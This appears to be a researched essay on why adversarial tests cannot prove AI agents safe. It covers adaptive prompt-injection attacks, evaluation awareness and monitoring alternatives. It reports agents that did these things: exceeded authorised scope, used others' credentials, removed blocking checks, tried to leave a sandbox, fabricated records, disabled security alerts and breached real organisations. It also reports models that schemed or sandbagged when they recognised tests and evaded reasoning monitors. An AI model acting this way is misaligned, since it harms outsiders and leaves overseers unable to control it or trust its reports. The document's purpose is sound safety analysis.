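Test results can also lead a developer to withhold a model. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico also links the decision to concern about unauthorised attacks.

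This decision went further than repairing one check. Filters can block particular kinds of cyber activity, but a model could exceed its authority in many other ways, such as by using credentials nobody meant it to have. Without the test's counts and scenarios, outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released.

By December 2026, OpenAI had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. AISI tested a version without those safeguards, and it solved the institute's most advanced cyber challenge in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50. The test measured how well the model could attack a target it had permission to attack. It didn't measure whether the model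 would leave other targets alone, which was the question that had held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

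## What can adversarial testing not show?

A test in which nothing goes wrong puts an upper limit on an agent's failure rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero. The limit holds only for the kinds of situation the testers tried, and only if the agent behaves in use as it did in the test. That is doubtful for recent models because they often recognise tests.

### How much a clean result proves

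If an agent fails in a proportion *p* of cases and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For large *n*, that chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. At any higher failure rate, testers would see at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so if they see none, they can rule out such rates with 95% confidence.

None of Trajectory Labs' 720 attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.4%, or four in 1,000. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If an agent that resists a scenario once will nearly always resist it again, the nine repeats add very little information, and the limit is closer to 3/72, or about 4%. The right limit is somewhere between the two.

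Results for an older model suggest that repeating a test can reveal much less than trying new scenarios. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, about eight would have been enough to reach that rate. Attacks probably succeeded easily on some targets and almost never on others. Testers with a fixed budget should spend most of it on new scenarios, with enough repeats to catch failures that occur only some of the time.

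Very low failure rates take many trials to demonstrate. To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. If one of those trials failed, they could show only that the rate is below about one in 6,300. They would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to support the original claim. Even then, a refund agent that settles 1,000 claims a day could fail about once every ten days.

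### Situations nobody tried

These limits apply only if the trials resemble the agent's real work. Suppose the shop runs 30,000 clean trials, but in none of them does someone return a gift that another person bought. If 1% of real claims are like this and the agent mishandles a fifth of them, it fails on 20 claims in every 10,000, which is 20 times the limit the shop thought it had established.

No list of test scenarios can be complete, though a longer one would help. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can write down every sequence of actions an agent might take. An agent that makes ten calls with 20 tools to choose from has about 10 trillion possible sequences. Most of these make no sense, but testers can't know in advance which of the others would do harm. Mitchell and colleagues add that thorough tests of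 multi-step behaviour cost more than most companies that use agents can afford.

A clean result also covers only the version the testers tried. Li, Hu and colleagues found that the harness alone can make a large difference, so a shop that changes its agent's harness, model or instructions can't assume its earlier trials still apply.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing an agent against a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how well it would resist an attacker who can see an attack fail and write a better one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them over 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero.

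An attacker who knows much less can also do considerable damage. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences with five models. They simulated an attacker who couldn't see inside the agent, didn't know which defence it had, and learned only which attempts succeeded. A language model used those results to write the next attempt. One defence, a filter designed to detect prompt injection, stopped every attack in a fixed benchmark when it protected GPT-4o-mini, but attacks adapted to it succeeded 28.0% of the time.

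GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so the 28.0% is a poor guide to current agents. The results for the ten defences are more informative. Most either let attacks through or made the agent considerably less useful. Five kept the success rate of the fixed attacks near zero on that model, but only one of those, Progent, also withstood the adapted attacks. Ma and colleagues found that protection came mainly from defences that restrict what an agent may do, which don't have to recognise malicious text. In the refund shop, the equivalent would be a harness that only refunds the card used for the order.

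Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user let the material the agent would read determine the action, as in "do whatever this email asks", than when the user named the action. People often delegate this loosely, so a test that uses only precise requests will underestimate the risk.

A failed adaptive attack is also weak evidence of robustness. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist prompt injection, tested an automated attacker that improves by learning from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defence, the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not report this as robustness, because a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A different attacker, or the same one with a better starting point, might have succeeded.

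#### Attacks borrowed from another model

Testers often reuse attacks that worked on an earlier model, which can make a newer one look safer than it is. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Attacks that worked on the most robust models transferred to the others at rates of 44% to 81%, but attacks that worked on weaker models rarely succeeded against more robust ones.

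This matters for the clean result from Trajectory Labs because its testers had developed their attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7. If the newer models are more robust, the competition suggests that few of those attacks would transfer to them, even if attacks written for the newer models could succeed. A model's score also depends on the test. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts in a more general test by the security company Gray Swan.

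### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Made-up data, inconsistent tool replies and obstacles that look designed to provoke a reaction can reveal a test. OpenAI discusses the problem in *How we measure alignment* (2026) and, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), says that each generation of models is better at noticing such clues. A newer model may therefore find a test environment artificial even if it seemed realistic to an older one.

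In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to covertly pursue unintended goals, a behaviour known as scheming. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that deceptive behaviour fell from around 13% to 0.4% in models such as OpenAI's o3. But the models often noted in their reasoning that they were in a test, and the researchers showed that this recognition reduced scheming. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognised the test.

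Researchers can't measure a model's awareness of being tested just by reading what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and mentioned its awareness in 11% of interactions. A tester who counted only the mentions would have wrongly concluded that awareness was falling.

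Anthropic also looks inside the model for signs that it is aware of being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it reported that this awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from its automated safety audits, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, since a reader can't correct the audit's results without knowing at least the direction of the error. OpenAI reported more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to documentation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

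#### Does awareness make models behave better or worse?

Awareness of being tested has had only a small effect on some models. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal signs of this awareness, some kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as going along with misuse, rose modestly, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may behave worse when it thinks a situation is real. But suspicion of a test may also help it recognise malicious requests, in which case suppressing that suspicion would have weakened a useful defence. Anthropic later wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 stated its awareness significantly more often than earlier models had, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

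peralice (2026) found a larger effect in a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. On a task designed to tempt it, the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, though it cheated very little on most of the tasks designed to tempt it. peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative.

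Awareness of being tested can also make an agent look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. It also reports that the models, in their reasoning, described the situation as a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

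The agents' beliefs about what the test measured mattered more. When agents correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook the warning for an attack and ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen then told agents only that this was an evaluation, which made no significant difference. Naming the correct aim raised success substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it.

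This may explain why the line peralice added had such an effect, since it identified behaviour as what was being measured. Testers can therefore run the same scenarios with a correct aim, a wrong aim and no aim stated, and treat large differences as a sign that the score reflects guesses about the test. Hsu and Arnesen's study comes from OpenAI itself and could match test cases to real ones only approximately, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

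A related problem is that a model could hold back in tests of dangerous abilities to look less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats this as possible and accepts that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

### What a sandbox leaves out

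Most sandboxes copy an agent's software but not the organisation around it. Testers create fresh accounts with the intended permissions, whereas PocketOS's agent found an old token that had more permissions than its owner knew. Somebody also watches the results of a sandbox test, but in real use an alert may go to a shared inbox, as Knight's 97 emails did, or to staff who let the run continue, as at OpenAI on 27 June.

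The simulated reviewer is often the least realistic part of an adversarial test. Unlike a person, a script doesn't get tired, go home or approve a claim without reading it. The simulated colleague in the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues had all the answers and was always available. That design is reasonable for measuring whether an agent asks questions, but it provides very little evidence of how much harm those questions would prevent in practice.

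A test with a simulated supervisor who always decides correctly can even favor the more dangerous of two agents. Suppose 40 of the shop's 1,000 daily claims are bad. Version A of the agent hands over 60 claims to the supervisor, including 30 bad ones, while version B hands over 400, including 38 bad ones. The supervisor stops 30 bad claims with version A and 38 with version B, so the shop would choose B.

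A real supervisor who needs six minutes per claim can review all 60 claims from version A, but only 80 of the 400 from version B. If she catches 90% of the bad claims she reviews and approves the unreviewed claims without reading them, she stops 27 bad claims with version A and about seven with version B. The shop could discover this before choosing a version by giving its simulated supervisor a daily review limit and a realistic error rate, and by leaving some requests unanswered. It would first have to measure those figures on its own staff.

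### Tests that harm outsiders

Several tests in 2026 caused the kind of harm they were meant to measure. OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal, and AISI's July test exposed the maintainers of a public software project to an attempted attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

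Ward (2026) argues in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that testers may not let an AI break the law to measure how far it will go. This rule is sound for any test that could affect outsiders, who have not agreed to the risk and can't prepare for it. It still allows testers to study the same behaviour in a closed simulation, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra.

A model is more likely to recognise that it is being tested in a closed simulation than on the real internet. Connecting an agent to real systems produces more natural behaviour but puts strangers at risk. For dangerous abilities, it is better to use a less realistic test and be open about that weakness. Before the agent starts, testers should also try to reach outside systems from the sandbox, and they should have software end the run at the first contact with a real system.

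### What a found failure is worth

People who rely on adversarial testing can reply that it was never meant to prove safety. A single skipped escalation proves that an agent can skip one, which even thousands of clean trials can't rule out. OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, these agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricated records without telling the user. A developer can start fixing each of these problems without knowing how common it is.

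Retests on unseen cases can show whether a fix worked, as Apollo Research's did for Claude Code's automated check. The check improved, even if nobody knows the failure rate in ordinary use.

The reply is right about repairs, but a company deciding whether to use an agent needs to know how often it will fail. Adversarial audits can't show this, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the results depend on the auditors' access and resources. Hsu and Arnesen's results also weaken the reply a little. Some of the failures in their test probably occurred because the agents misread the test's purpose, so a developer who trained them to pass it might be correcting a problem that is much rarer in real work.

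### What can cover the gaps

#### Real inputs with the effects blocked

A company can run an agent on real inputs while the harness blocks its actions. In the shop, the agent would receive every real claim and decide what to do, but the payment tool would only record the decision, and staff would settle the claims as before. The shop could then compare the agent's decisions with the staff's. This avoids the problem of unrepresentative scenarios, because the claims arrive in their natural mix.

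Past records don't make rare failures much easier to measure. If 50 of the 1,000 daily claims need a supervisor, the shop would need 600 days to collect 30,000 such claims. The records will also contain few attacks if nobody has yet tried to cheat the agent. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) similarly argues that replayed logs show what has already happened and may contain too few rare but serious cases. Bousetouane works for the maker of a testing tool that generates such cases, but the point still holds.

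Blocked actions also make long tasks less realistic. When a payment is blocked, no customer reply or second claim follows, so the trial can't show how the agent would handle either.

OpenAI uses a version of this method before it releases a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how researchers take recent conversations from real use, remove identifying details, and have the new model respond. These conversations contain few signs of a test. In an online discussion of the paper, one contributor reported that signs of test awareness were less common in these simulations than in real use when no tools had to be simulated. Agents are harder to test this way because a simulated tool that gives inconsistent replies can reveal the test.

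Outside evaluators usually can't repeat these tests because, as OpenAI notes, user conversations are private and developers generally can't share them. The public therefore has to trust the developer's own account of its most realistic tests.

#### A staged release

In a staged release, a company gives an agent a small amount of real work and adds more if the results are good. The shop might start with ten claims a day of at most $20 each, which limits the loss to $200 a day. Unlike a blocked trial, a staged release involves real customers, reviewers and consequences. The company can also try an agent on its own staff first. OpenAI did this in 2026 with a model built for long tasks, and paused internal use after a series of incidents.

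Early stages can still make human review look better than it is. A supervisor will probably read one case a day carefully, but may not read the hundredth case in a day. Thieves may also ignore an agent that can pay only $20. The shop should measure its reviewers' catch rate again at each stage and treat every increase in the payment limit as a new risk.

#### Monitoring in use

Monitoring covers situations that nobody thought to test, and it continues after the agent, its users or its permissions have changed. OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards for long tasks to assess whole sequences of actions and what they are leading to. This could catch steps that are acceptable on their own but harmful in combination.

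But monitoring often detects harm only after the harm has begun, and an agent can disable monitoring without meaning to cause harm. Infobae describes a case at OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and switched them off. A company can prevent this particular failure by not giving the agent permission to change the monitoring.

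Monitors that read a model's reasoning help only if someone acts on their alerts, and they may also become less reliable. According to OpenAI's documentation, as quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

#### Incident reports

Incident reports can show testers failures they didn't imagine. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI built new adversarial tests from the failures it had observed. It says that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, though this is the company's own account. Many artificial tests lack that link to real use. If companies shared their incident reports, the refund shop could test its agent for a failure that another shop had already suffered.

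Such reports come too late to help the first victim. Like METR's collection, they also omit failures that nobody noticed, and readers can't calculate a failure rate from them without a count of comparable tasks.
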